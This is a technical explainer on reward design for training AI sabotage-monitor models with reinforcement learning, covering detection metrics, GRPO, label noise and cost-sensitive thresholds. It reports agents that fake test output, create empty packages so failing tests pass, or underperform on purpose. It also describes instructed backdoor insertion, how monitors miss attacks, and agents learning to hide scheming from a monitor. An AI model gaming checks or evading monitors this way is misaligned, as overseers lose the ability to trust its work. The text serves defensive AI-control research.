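# Reward design for training AI monitor models with reinforcement learning

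## What a monitor model is and how reinforcement learning trains it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, and by reading the results. A monitor model, or monitor, is a second language model that reads the record of that work and judges whether the agent misbehaved. The misbehaviour here is sabotage, in which an agent pursues a harmful aim that its user never gave it, often while also doing the job the user asked for. Monitors are part of AI control, the field that studies how to get useful work from an agent that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. People cannot check every step agents take, so a monitor reads everything and passes them the small part that looks suspicious.

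A developer can make a monitor by writing instructions for an existing model, by training a model on examples of good judgements, or by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgements, a formula called the reward gives each one a score, and training makes the high-scoring judgements more likely. The monitor will tend to do more of whatever raises its score, including things the developer never intended, so much of its behavior depends on how the developer writes the formula.

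### What a monitor reads and writes

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, tested monitors on 7,500 trajectories. In one setting, an agent had to add a storage bucket to a cloud configuration, and in some runs it also had secret instructions to insert a backdoor with administrator rights. A run in which the agent planted the backdoor is a sabotage trajectory and belongs to the positive class. A run in which it only worked on the bucket is a benign trajectory and belongs to the negative class, even if the agent did the work clumsily or failed.

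The monitor does not need to see everything. Storf and colleagues removed the agent's private reasoning because it may misstate why the agent acted, may be illegible, and may not exist in future models. Their monitors saw user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, wrote out some reasoning, and ended with a suspicion score, a whole number from 1 to 10. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the score can be read as the probability that the trajectory is sabotage, though an untrained monitor's scores won't necessarily behave like probabilities.

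A monitor can also simply flag or not flag what it reviews. A test prompt in *AgentDoG* (2026), a work on safety classifiers for agents, instructs the model to print only "safe" or "unsafe". Storf and colleagues found that the ten-point score did significantly better than a yes-or-no answer when false alarms had to be rare. A score also lets the people who use the monitor choose the trade-off between missed sabotage and false alarms, which is built into the model when it gives only a verdict.

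A monitor can describe harmful behaviour in its reasoning and still give it too low a score. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) sorted 1,200 failures of six inexpensive monitors on attacks that were hard to spot. In 621 of them, the monitor missed the attack altogether. In nearly half, the monitor noticed the harmful behaviour but still failed. It described the behaviour and then accepted an innocent explanation in 273 cases, and it identified the attack but scored it too low in 272.

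### From scores to flags

To act on the scores, the people who run the monitor pick a threshold. Every trajectory that scores above it gets a flag and goes to a human reviewer. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of sabotage trajectories that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign trajectories that it flags. A lower threshold catches more of both, so nobody can choose the two rates independently. Ben-Levi and colleagues fix the FPR first, because reviewers have little time. They run a monitor $M$ on benign trajectories, set the threshold $q_\alpha$ so that no more than a share $\alpha$ of them score above it, and look for the monitor whose scores $s_M$ give the highest TPR under that limit:

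$$\max_{M} \Pr[s_M > q_\alpha \mid \text{sabotage}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s_M > q_\alpha \mid \text{benign}] \le \alpha.$$

How low the limit has to be depends on the base rate, the share of trajectories that are sabotage. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 trajectories and 100 of them are sabotage, a base rate of 1%. At a TPR of 80%, the monitor flags 80 of the sabotage trajectories. At an FPR of 2%, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. Precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are sabotage, is then 80 out of 278, or about 29%. The table keeps the TPR at 80% and varies only the FPR.

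| FPR | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 495 | about 14% |
| 2% | 80 | 198 | about 29% |
| 0.2% | 80 | about 20 | about 80% |

Ben-Levi and colleagues report TPR at a 5% false positive rate. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but in this example six of every seven flags would be false. Researchers seldom report TPR at much lower false positive rates, partly because doing so requires many benign trajectories. The team set its threshold with 620, of which 31 may score above it at a 5% rate. At 0.2%, only one may, which is too few to estimate the rate well.

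Precision changes with the base rate even when the monitor stays the same. If half of the 10,000 trajectories were sabotage, a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2% would raise 4,000 true flags and 100 false ones, giving a precision of nearly 98%. Storf and colleagues split all their datasets evenly between the two classes, so precision measured on them would be far too high for a deployment where sabotage is rare.

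Accuracy is an even poorer guide. A monitor that never flags anything correctly classifies 9,900 of the 10,000 trajectories, for an accuracy of 99%. The monitor that catches 80 attacks at an FPR of 2% correctly classifies 9,782, for a lower accuracy of 97.8%. On such data, a reward based only on correct verdicts would also favour the monitor that never flags anything.

Some measures, such as AUROC, cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. It is also the probability that a random sabotage trajectory scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

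Two monitors can have the same AUROC even if one makes reviewers read far more benign trajectories before they find an attack. Suppose the first monitor scores 80% of the sabotage trajectories above every benign one and the other 20% below every benign one. The second scores every sabotage trajectory above 80% of the benign ones and below the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. In the running example, the first monitor catches 80 attacks without any false flags, while the second requires reviewers to read 1,980 benign trajectories before they reach the first attack.

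Partial AUROC measures the area under only the low-FPR end of the curve. Storf and colleagues use the range from 0 to 0.20 and divide the area by 0.20, so a perfect monitor scores 1.0 and a random one scores 0.1. The two monitors just described would score 0.8 and 0. The cut-off, which they call pragmatic, is still generous, because an FPR of 0.20 is the rate that produces those 1,980 false flags.

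AUROC and partial AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so halving every score changes neither. Calibration depends on the values of the scores. A monitor is calibrated if 30% of the trajectories it scores at 0.3 are sabotage, and likewise for every other score. Researchers usually measure miscalibration by sorting a model's outputs into bins by score, taking the gap in each bin between the average score and the actual share of positives, and averaging the gaps. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a calibrated model may still be unable to tell cases apart. The paper studies models' confidence in their own answers, but the point also applies to monitors. If 100 of 10,000 trajectories are sabotage, a monitor that gives every trajectory a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but has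 an AUROC of 0.5.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training monitor models. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model similar to a sabotage monitor, to read agent trajectories and mark each step as correct or incorrect. Scout looks for mistakes whether or not the agent meant harm. A training step would work the same way for a monitor that outputs a suspicion score.

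The step starts with a trajectory and its label, for example the run with the backdoor, labelled as sabotage. The model reads the trajectory and writes several judgements, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Each judgement, including its reasoning and score, is called a rollout. Rahman and colleagues sample four per trajectory. Suppose that in three of the four, the model treats the new administrator role as part of the job and gives a low score, while in the fourth it notes that nobody asked for the role and gives 0.9. A simple reward is 1 for a score on the correct side of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

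GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of its group. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define the advantage of rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ rollouts as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The fourth rollout gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. The update changes the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. More exactly, it raises the average over the group of

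$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping stops a rollout from earning more once its probability has moved outside a band set by $\epsilon$. The last term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a fixed reference model. In Scout's training each step covers 32 trajectories and so 128 rollouts.

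If all four rollouts had ended with 0.9, every reward would have equalled the mean, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the trajectory. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, notes that, in general, the signal depends on the group's size and how much its rewards differ. Dividing by the standard deviation also introduces a bias.

### Why imitation usually comes first

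Before reinforcement learning, most developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example outputs word by word. For Scout, Rahman and colleagues gave a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, each training trajectory and its correct labels and had it write an analysis. They kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. SFT on 1,904 trajectories taught Scout the format and the basic skill before they trained it with GRPO. The verifier in *AgentV-RL* (2026), which checks solutions to problems, went through the same two stages.

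One reason for this order is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes. Wang and colleagues asked three reasoning models how confident they were in their answers, and fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5. When they then trained one of the models with a reward for calibration, its confidence levels still clustered around a few values. By the same logic, a monitor can't be rewarded for a score near 0.4 if it never writes one.

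The other reason for SFT is to make the model's reasoning legible. SFT is not strictly necessary, since Guo and colleagues skipped it for an early version of their model and its score on a mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and they began training the next version with thousands of written examples. Illegible reasoning is a larger drawback for a monitor than for a mathematics model, because a reviewer may well need to read the monitor's reasoning to decide whether a flag is justified.

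Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from grades on its own judgements. A model trained only with SFT has copied good judgements but, as Rahman and colleagues put it, "never learns from its own analyses". SFT also has no natural way to penalise some mistakes more than others. The standard SFT loss gives the word that turns "safe" into "unsafe" the same weight as any other word in the example. A developer can repeat some examples more often, but that only changes what the model copies. A reward can set one penalty for missing an attack and another for flagging innocent work, and apply both to what the monitor wrote.

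The measured gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, are modest so far. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read whole agent trajectories, choose the safety policy that applies, and label the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe, which is a broader task than detecting sabotage. The model's average F1 over six benchmarks, a score that combines precision and TPR, rose from 58.5 before training to 87.0 after SFT and 88.2 after GRPO. GRPO raised F1 on five of the benchmarks but lowered it on the sixth, from 72.2 to 62.8.

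Even the large SFT gain should be interpreted cautiously, because the untrained model had only a general instruction. Storf and colleagues compared SFT with the best of 15 prompts on the same open model, using 2,000 synthetic trajectories for training and about 6,700 more realistic ones for testing. They found no significant difference, though they tried only one fine-tuning configuration and warn that more extensive training might do better. A fair test of any trained monitor should still include a well-prompted untrained model for comparison.

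### Training the monitor and training the agent

The training described so far changes only the monitor's weights, using trajectories the agent has already finished. A developer could instead use a monitor's scores as a reward to train the agent. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes training of this kind, in which automated evaluators grade an agent's runs and GRPO updates the agent.

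Training an agent against a monitor carries very different risks from training the monitor itself. Storf and colleagues warn that training an agent against scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, might only teach the agent to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it, and that nobody can yet reliably tell which has happened. An agent rewarded for low suspicion scores has an incentive to produce trajectories that look clean to that particular monitor. The monitor's own reward does not create this incentive, but a developer would create it by later using the monitor's scores to reward an agent.

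The monitor's reward starts with the labels, which define the correct answers. The designer then sets penalties for missed attacks and false flags, chooses a rule that rewards calibrated suspicion scores, and may add a reward for ranking sabotage above benign work. If sabotage is rare in the training data, the reward needs to correct for that. The designer may also reward the monitor's reasoning, in addition to its score. GRPO converts the total reward into advantages, which changes some of these incentives. The last step is to test whether the monitor has learned to get a high reward without detecting sabotage.

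## Turning labelled trajectories into a training target

A trajectory's label is the only information the training code has about what the agent really did. If the label is wrong, the monitor gets a higher reward for the wrong answer than for the right one, so a developer needs to know how the labels were produced and which mistakes they are likely to contain.

### Labels from instructions and from outcomes

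Agents seldom sabotage their work on their own, so researchers instruct them to. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, searched its archive of agent runs for misconduct and found 103 runs in which an agent cheated on a task unprompted, but no natural cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). To get examples of sandbagging and sabotage, METR wrote prompts that asked for them. These runs make up 1,505 of the 10,919 in its dataset, MALT.

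ControlArena, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute for running agents in sandboxes, has two modes. In honest mode, the agent gets only its main task. In attack mode, it also gets a harmful side task and an instruction to avoid detection, which researchers delete from the record before a monitor reads it. The easiest way to label a run is by its mode, counting attack mode as sabotage and honest mode as benign.

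The mode is often the wrong label, for both attack and honest runs. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, a blog post by a team that develops prompted monitors, describes attack-mode agents that refused the side task or immediately submitted an empty answer. It also describes honest-mode agents that cheated, some by making up passing test output after the real tests had failed, and others by creating empty software packages so that failing tests would pass.

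A stricter method is to check whether the harmful act took place. For their test set, Storf and colleagues used only side tasks that a program could verify. If an agent's side task was to disable a monitoring function, for example, the program ran the function afterwards to test whether it still worked. They kept an attack-mode run only if the check confirmed the sabotage, which excluded about 49% of these runs.

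That share indicates how inaccurate mode labels can be. If there were 1,000 runs in each mode and all 490 unverified attack-mode runs were harmless, labelling by mode would mark 490 of 1,490 benign runs as sabotage, or 33%. The real figure is lower because some of the 490 agents tried and failed, but the environment can't show how many, since it looks the same after a failed attempt as after no attempt. Excluding these runs keeps the labels clean but also removes the failed attempts. An agent that tries to plant a backdoor and fails has still pursued a harmful aim, and a monitor trained only on verified successes never earns a reward for catching a failed attempt.

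### Relabelling with the help of language models

*Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* kept the unverified runs and relabelled them. It counted a run as scheming if the agent seemed to knowingly pursue misaligned goals or deliberately exploit its reward.

| Mode | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A check confirms the side task | Scheming |
| Attack | No confirmation, but a model that knows the side task finds an attempt | Scheming |
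| Attack | No confirmation, and the model finds no attempt | A person decides |
| Honest | Models search for several kinds of misconduct | A person decides after seeing the results |

The team split every dataset evenly between the two classes. It then wrote nine monitor prompts, merged the best parts of the top three into a fourth, and tried these four prompts with three models. The best combination of prompt and model had an AUROC of 99.3% on the ControlArena data and 93.9% on a test set of coding tasks, where the misconduct was cheating on the tests. The team didn't change the monitor's weights, so neither figure is evidence about reinforcement learning. The first figure is also biased upward, because the team used the same data to choose the best combination. In the comments, a team member adds that their first prompt had reached 93.5% on the test set, so the search gained 0.4 points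 there.

The team warns that its labels are biased. The labelling models and the monitors probably share blind spots, so people mostly correct the errors that are easy for a language model to find, and the hard ones remain in the labels. This makes later monitors look better than they are. The team expects the effect to be small. It calculates that if 4% of labels were wrong and a monitor caught 60% of those errors, accuracy would rise by at most about 0.8 points.

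The same bias does more damage in reinforcement learning than in testing, where it slightly inflates the score. If every labelling model misses a subtle attack, the attack keeps a benign label, and a monitor loses reward for spotting it. One commenter on the post made the related objection that the cases all the models miss may be the most important ones to test on.

Storf and colleagues deal with shared blind spots by giving the labelling model information that the monitor lacks. Their "privileged verifier" receives the planned attack along with the transcript, and only has to check whether the agent carried it out. The blog post's team did much the same for attack-mode runs. Honest-mode runs have no planned attack to give the labelling model, so unprompted misconduct is the hardest kind to label.

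### What wrong labels do to a calibrated score

Suppose a trajectory has a true probability $p$ of being sabotage, given everything the monitor can see. Let $a$ be the share of sabotage trajectories with a benign label and $b$ the share of benign trajectories with a sabotage label. The trajectory can get a sabotage label in two ways. Either it is sabotage and the labeller noticed, or it is benign and the labeller made a mistake. A reward for calibration pays most when the monitor states the probability of the *label*, so the best-paid score is

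$$s = p(1-a) + (1-p)b = b + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

When $b$ is 5%, the monitor gets the most reward by giving a certainly clean trajectory a score of 0.05. If a missed attack is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to flag every trajectory that scores above 1/21, or about 0.048. A monitor that had learned its target perfectly would therefore flag every trajectory it read.

Errors in the other direction, where misconduct is labelled benign, push scores down. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed benign without manual review, or about 490, are mislabelled. MALT also has 1,676 runs with confirmed misconduct, much of it milder than sabotage, so a developer who trained on all the labels as they stand would have an $a$ of roughly 23%. A monitor would then maximise its expected reward by giving a trajectory with a 6% chance of misconduct a score of 0.046, just under the threshold.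 METR reports its own monitoring results only on the reviewed runs.

As long as $a + b$ is below 1, the score that earns the highest expected reward still rises with $p$, so the noise shifts the scores without changing their order. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon et al., 2015) shows that a developer can optimise AUROC without knowing the error rates. A developer who knows them can adjust the threshold. With $a$ at 10% and $b$ at 5%, the threshold of 0.048 becomes $0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.048$, or about 0.09.

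Another option is to correct the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning problems with verifiers that sometimes accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. One correction rescales the reward so that on average it equals the reward from a perfect verifier. The other reweights the updates and needs only the rate at which the verifier rejects right answers. Both improved training in a GRPO-style pipeline, and the second was more stable under heavy noise. A monitor is a harder case because all the rollouts on a trajectory share one label, so a wrong label makes the rewards wrong for the whole group.

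These corrections assume that every example in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, which is almost certainly false for relabelled data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the more general case where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. If the labellers miss one kind of attack every time, $a$ is 1 for that kind. The score that maximises expected reward is then 0 for an unmistakable attack of that kind and $b$ for clean work, so any threshold that catches the attack also flags the clean work.

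*TraCeS* (2025), from a neighbouring field, provides some evidence on how much random label noise a trained detector can tolerate. It trains an estimator of when an agent has broken a safety constraint, and its robustness test flips up to 20% of the labels. The method still worked with moderate noise, but at 20% it typically became more conservative. The formula predicts this kind of caution, since clean work should score 0.2 when both error rates are 20%. However, random flips are a milder test than errors that cluster on the subtlest attacks.

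### How bad conduct has to be

A developer who uses binary labels has to decide what counts as sabotage. In the blog post's data, an agent that faked a test result has the same label as one that planted a backdoor. One commenter objected that faking results is laziness and that flagging it raises false alarms for anyone looking for saboteurs, and suggested separate labels for laziness and malice. An earlier commenter had asked whether such different behaviours belong in one category. The team replied that it knew of no public dataset with the egregious scheming it cared about most, so it also trained on what current models readily do. Storf and colleagues avoided this dispute in their test data by choosing clearly egregious side tasks, which makes the labels easy to defend but leaves few borderline cases.

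Labelling trajectories on a scale would keep more information, but it changes what the score means. Suppose a monitor is certain that an agent skipped one minor test and did nothing worse. The right score might be 0.3 on a severity scale, but it should be close to 0 as a probability of sabotage. If the training data mixes the two, a score of 0.3 no longer has a fixed meaning, and comparing it with a threshold based on how bad each type of error is makes little sense. Training the score on a binary label and recording severity separately is cleaner, and the developer can still use severity to penalize serious misses more heavily. MALT's labels allow for this, since a run can have several, such as reward hacking or giving up early, and users decide which ones matter to them.

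Training on binary labels can produce all-or-nothing scores, but it doesn't have to. When Storf and colleagues fine-tuned a monitor by SFT, the target was 1 for every benign trajectory and 10 for every scheming one. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of the monitor's scores on validation data had collapsed to 1 or 10 by step 80, and its ranking of trajectories got much worse. They settled on a rate 20 times lower. A reward can instead be designed so that, if three in ten trajectories of some kind are sabotage, the monitor gets the highest average reward by scoring them all at 0.3. Storf and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the methods they did not try.

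### Benign work that looks suspicious

If all the benign trajectories are tidy, a monitor can earn its reward by flagging anything messy, so some benign examples need to look bad. *ScopeJudge* (2026) uses 30 tasks that tempt security agents to exceed their permissions, and experts label every tool call as in or out of scope. Some agents stay in scope throughout, and a good monitor has to let all their calls through. A commenter on the blog post suggested adding other hard cases, such as trajectories in which the user asks for something slightly suspicious and long ones in which the user gets annoyed with the agent.

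The two classes should otherwise be as alike as possible. Kucukkurt and Elasky, in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, paired 550 existing attack trajectories with 550 new benign ones from the same agent model and the same 116 tasks. Even then, a monitor could have told the classes apart by superficial differences alone. The attacking agent named the argument "cmd" in every shell command, while the benign agent named it "command". Every benign run ended with a submit step, compared with 78% of the attacks. The researchers renamed the argument and cut the submit steps, but some differences remain. For example, the benign runs use the text editor 6.4 times per run, compared with 5.1 for the attacks.

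A cue like "cmd" would be especially harmful in reinforcement learning. Rollouts that relied on it would always be right, and GRPO would reinforce them over rollouts that reasoned about what the agent did.

METR also found that instructed agents often mentioned in their private reasoning that they had been told to sabotage the task, which a monitor could use as a clue. It had another model rewrite these passages, so that "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task", and put every run through the same editing so that the editing itself would not be a clue. A monitor trained on MALT might still partly learn to recognise how one model writes, because all the sandbagging runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while MALT as a whole covers 21 models.

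Developers using matched data still have to decide what to do with benign runs that look like attacks. Kucukkurt and Elasky used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen their benign runs and replaced the 12 it rated most suspicious. In nine, the agent had read a database key and used it where the task did not call for it, and in three it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. The researchers argue that leaving such runs in would unfairly penalise good monitors, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but the case for removing them from training data is weaker. Twelve in 550 is 2.2%, and at that rate the 9,900 benign trajectories from the earlier example would include 216 such accidents, more than twice the number of attacks. Training without any accidents labelled benign gives a monitor little incentive to score them lower than sabotage. A developer could keep these runs once a person has checked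 each one.

### What synthetic transcripts can teach

Running agents in real sandboxes is slow and expensive, and people can think of only a limited number of ways to cheat. Storf and colleagues therefore built two pipelines in which language models invented the training transcripts.

STRIDE builds each transcript from one of 77 settings, one of 376 user tasks and, for the positive class, one of 73 harmful aims. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the whole transcript at once, including the output of every tool. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates how realistic it is, and any transcript scoring below 7 out of 10 goes back with comments for another attempt. Most pass within three or four rounds. In Gloom, one copy of a model plays the agent and another simulates the computer, turn by turn. Gloom also tells some benign agents to be clumsy or make honest mistakes, which supplies the hard negatives needed to train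 a monitor. Its transcripts have a median length of about 21,800 tokens, compared with 4,500 for STRIDE.

Both pipelines check their labels with privileged verifiers. In early versions of STRIDE, the model that judged realism sometimes rated the sabotage itself as unrealistic, and the generator responded by removing it. Without the label check, the resulting harmless transcripts would have entered the positive class and raised $b$. The team fixed the problem by telling the judge to ignore the misaligned actions.

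Monitors chosen on the synthetic data also did well on realistic runs. The team picked the best of 45 combinations of prompt and model on each synthetic dataset. The one picked on STRIDE had a partial AUROC of 0.866, and the one picked on Gloom had 0.853. People and automated optimisers then tried to improve the best prompts, but only human editing on STRIDE improved performance on the realistic runs. In the other cases, performance stayed level or fell. From reading the results, the team concluded that the optimisation was increasingly exploiting quirks of the synthetic transcripts.

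More realistic data may not remove this ceiling. When the team tuned a monitor on 1,000 ControlArena trajectories, it reached only 0.81, although the tuning was limited and covered only some of the test environments. Reinforcement learning could overfit to the same quirks even more, because it can change a monitor far more than a rewritten prompt can. A developer who trains on synthetic transcripts should hold out some realistic runs and stop training when performance on them stops improving.

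### Finding false alarms among the flags

The false alarms of a monitor in use are another source of training data. They are benign trajectories that looked suspicious enough to trigger it, but someone has to find them among the real alarms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors for unsafe agent behaviour in general. Across four combinations of monitor and dataset, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors' scores did little to distinguish them, because real and false alarms received similar scores.

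Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier from examples of one class and an unlabelled pool that contains both classes. Here the "positive" class is safe behaviour. In each setting, the known examples are 40 trajectories that the monitor passed and that are verified as safe, and the unlabelled pool is the alarms. The simplest approach would treat every alarm as unsafe during training, which is a form of label noise and one of the cases Menon et al. cover.

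The known examples are safe trajectories the monitor passed, whereas the false alarms are safe trajectories it flagged. A classifier trained naively on the known examples may just learn to repeat the monitor's decisions. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses the general problem of labelled examples that are a biased sample of their class. Yan and colleagues first shift the safe examples towards the boundary between passed and flagged trajectories. They then reduce the training pressure on alarms that look as if they might be safe. Finally, they combine the rankings of several classifiers into one and refine it by comparing related alarms.

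The test had 510 alarms, of which 239 were false. A reviewer with time to check 27 would find about 13 false alarms by choosing at random and 12 by following the monitors' own scores. The best earlier positive-unlabelled method found 17, and the new one found about 23. Over the whole list, the ranking was much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.617.

This makes the method useful for deciding which alarms in a monitor's training data a person should read first, but using its output directly as labels would be a mistake. Even among the 27 alarms it ranked as most likely to be false, about four were real, and labelling those as benign would train the next monitor to ignore them.

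## Pricing missed attacks against false alarms

The threshold of 1/21 in the example about wrong labels came from counting a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A monitor that gives only a verdict can learn the same trade-off from its reward. The developer sets a reward for each of the four possible outcomes of a verdict.

### From four rewards to one threshold

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag |
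|---|---|---|
| Sabotage trajectory | Caught attack, $r_{\text{caught}}$ | Missed attack, $r_{\text{missed}}$ |
| Benign trajectory | False alarm, $r_{\text{alarm}}$ | Correct silence, $r_{\text{silence}}$ |

As before, a trajectory has a probability $p$ of being sabotage. Flagging it earns $p\,r_{\text{caught}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{alarm}}$ on average, and not flagging it earns $p\,r_{\text{missed}} + (1-p)\,r_{\text{silence}}$. Flagging therefore pays better when

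$$p\,(r_{\text{caught}} - r_{\text{missed}}) > (1-p)\,(r_{\text{silence}} - r_{\text{alarm}}).$$

The first bracket is the cost of a miss, $C_{\text{miss}}$: the reward a monitor loses by missing an attack instead of catching it. The second is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{\text{FA}}$. Rearranging gives the rule that earns the most reward, which is to flag when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{FA}}}{C_{\text{FA}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

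Elkan derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) for any classifier whose two kinds of error have different costs. GRPO can distort the ratio because it rescales the rewards within each group, but the formula still describes the threshold the developer is asking for.

Suppose correct verdicts earn 0, a missed attack earns −20 and a false alarm earns −1. The monitor should then flag any trajectory whose probability of being sabotage is above 1/21, or about 0.048. If a trajectory has a 10% chance of being sabotage, flagging it loses 0.9 on average and letting it through loses 2, so the monitor should flag it. If both errors earn −1, the threshold is 0.5, and the monitor should let through even a trajectory with a 40% chance of being sabotage.

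Some current detectors are trained with rewards that treat missed detections and false alarms as equally bad. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a model to detect made-up claims, giving it a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a model that labels requests harmful or harmless, using a binary reward from a second model that compares each output with the reference answer. Treating the two errors equally is reasonable when they do similar damage, which is unlikely for sabotage.

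Only the two differences matter. A reward of 5 for a caught attack and −15 for a missed one teaches the same behaviour as 0 and −20, because the difference is still 20. Multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number also leaves the threshold unchanged. Elkan points out that the table has only one degree of freedom that affects decisions.

One of Elkan's examples shows that the constants change the total but not the best decisions. A well-known dataset of loan applicants comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for either correct decision. Elkan objects that refusing an applicant moves no money, so the entry for a refusal should be the same whether or not the applicant would have defaulted. With that correction, a good loan earns 1, a bad loan loses 5 and any refusal is worth 0. The bank's total changes, but lending is still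 5 worse than refusing for a defaulter and 1 better for a good customer, so the bank should lend to the same people. Average reward is therefore a poor way to compare training runs for a monitor when their rewards have different constants.

The penalties alone can also be misleading. *SA-DRL* (Ferdous, Islam and Islam, 2026) trained ransomware detectors with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict, −2 for missed ransomware and −0.5 for a false alarm. Each error also forfeits the +1, so a miss lowers the reward by 3 and a false alarm lowers it by 1.5. The real ratio is therefore 2 to 1, as the paper calculates, rather than the 4 to 1 of the penalties. This puts the threshold for flagging at 1/3, while the penalties alone suggest 1/5. To get 1/5 without changing the other rewards, the penalty for a miss would have to be −5.

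The reward must also be lower for a missed attack than for a caught one, and lower for a false alarm than for correctly leaving a benign trajectory unflagged. If the monitor gets 1 for a caught attack and 0 for everything else, false alarms don't reduce its reward, so the best policy is to flag every trajectory.

### Estimating the ratio from harm and review time

One way to set the ratio is to estimate the reviewer time and harm that result from each outcome. Suppose a reviewer spends one unit of time on every flag, real or false, and catching an attack prevents harm equivalent to $H$ of those units. A caught attack and a false alarm then both receive a reward of −1, a missed attack receives $-H$, and correct silence receives 0. Missing an attack therefore lowers the reward by $H-1$ compared with catching it, and a false alarm lowers it by 1 compared with staying silent, so the threshold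 for flagging is an attack probability of $1/H$.

A ratio of 20 to 1 therefore means that catching an attack is worth 21 reviews. If a review takes half an hour, that is about ten hours of a reviewer's time, which seems far too little for catching a backdoor in an important system. If catching an attack is worth 1,000 reviews, the threshold falls to 0.001, and people have to read every trajectory unless the monitor puts the probability of an attack below 0.1%. A false alarm can also do more than take up a reviewer's time, for example if the agent has to stop until someone has read the flag.

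The harm also varies from case to case. Elkan describes a bank deciding whether to approve card payments. The bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment costs it the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. By the formula, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A monitor's reward could similarly penalise a miss more heavily when the agent had administrator rights than when it worked in an isolated sandbox, provided the trajectory shows which applied.

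### What a review budget implies about costs

Few developers can credibly estimate the harm from sabotage, but most know how many flags their reviewers can read. That budget leads to the problem Ben-Levi and colleagues study, which is to maximize the TPR while keeping the FPR at or below a limit $\alpha$. Statisticians call this Neyman-Pearson classification. The limit on the FPR implies a cost ratio between missed attacks and false alarms, even though the developer never has to state one.

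Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, make the connection with a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a hard limit with a price for exceeding it. With two classes, the monitor minimises

$$(1 - \text{TPR}) + \lambda\,(\text{FPR} - \alpha),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is an ordinary problem with two error costs. Let $B$ be the base rate. The miss rate is an average over the sabotage trajectories only, so each missed attack counts in proportion to $1/B$. Each false alarm counts in proportion to $\lambda/(1-B)$. The implied ratio is

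$$\frac{C_{\text{miss}}}{C_{\text{FA}}} = \frac{1-B}{\lambda B}.$$

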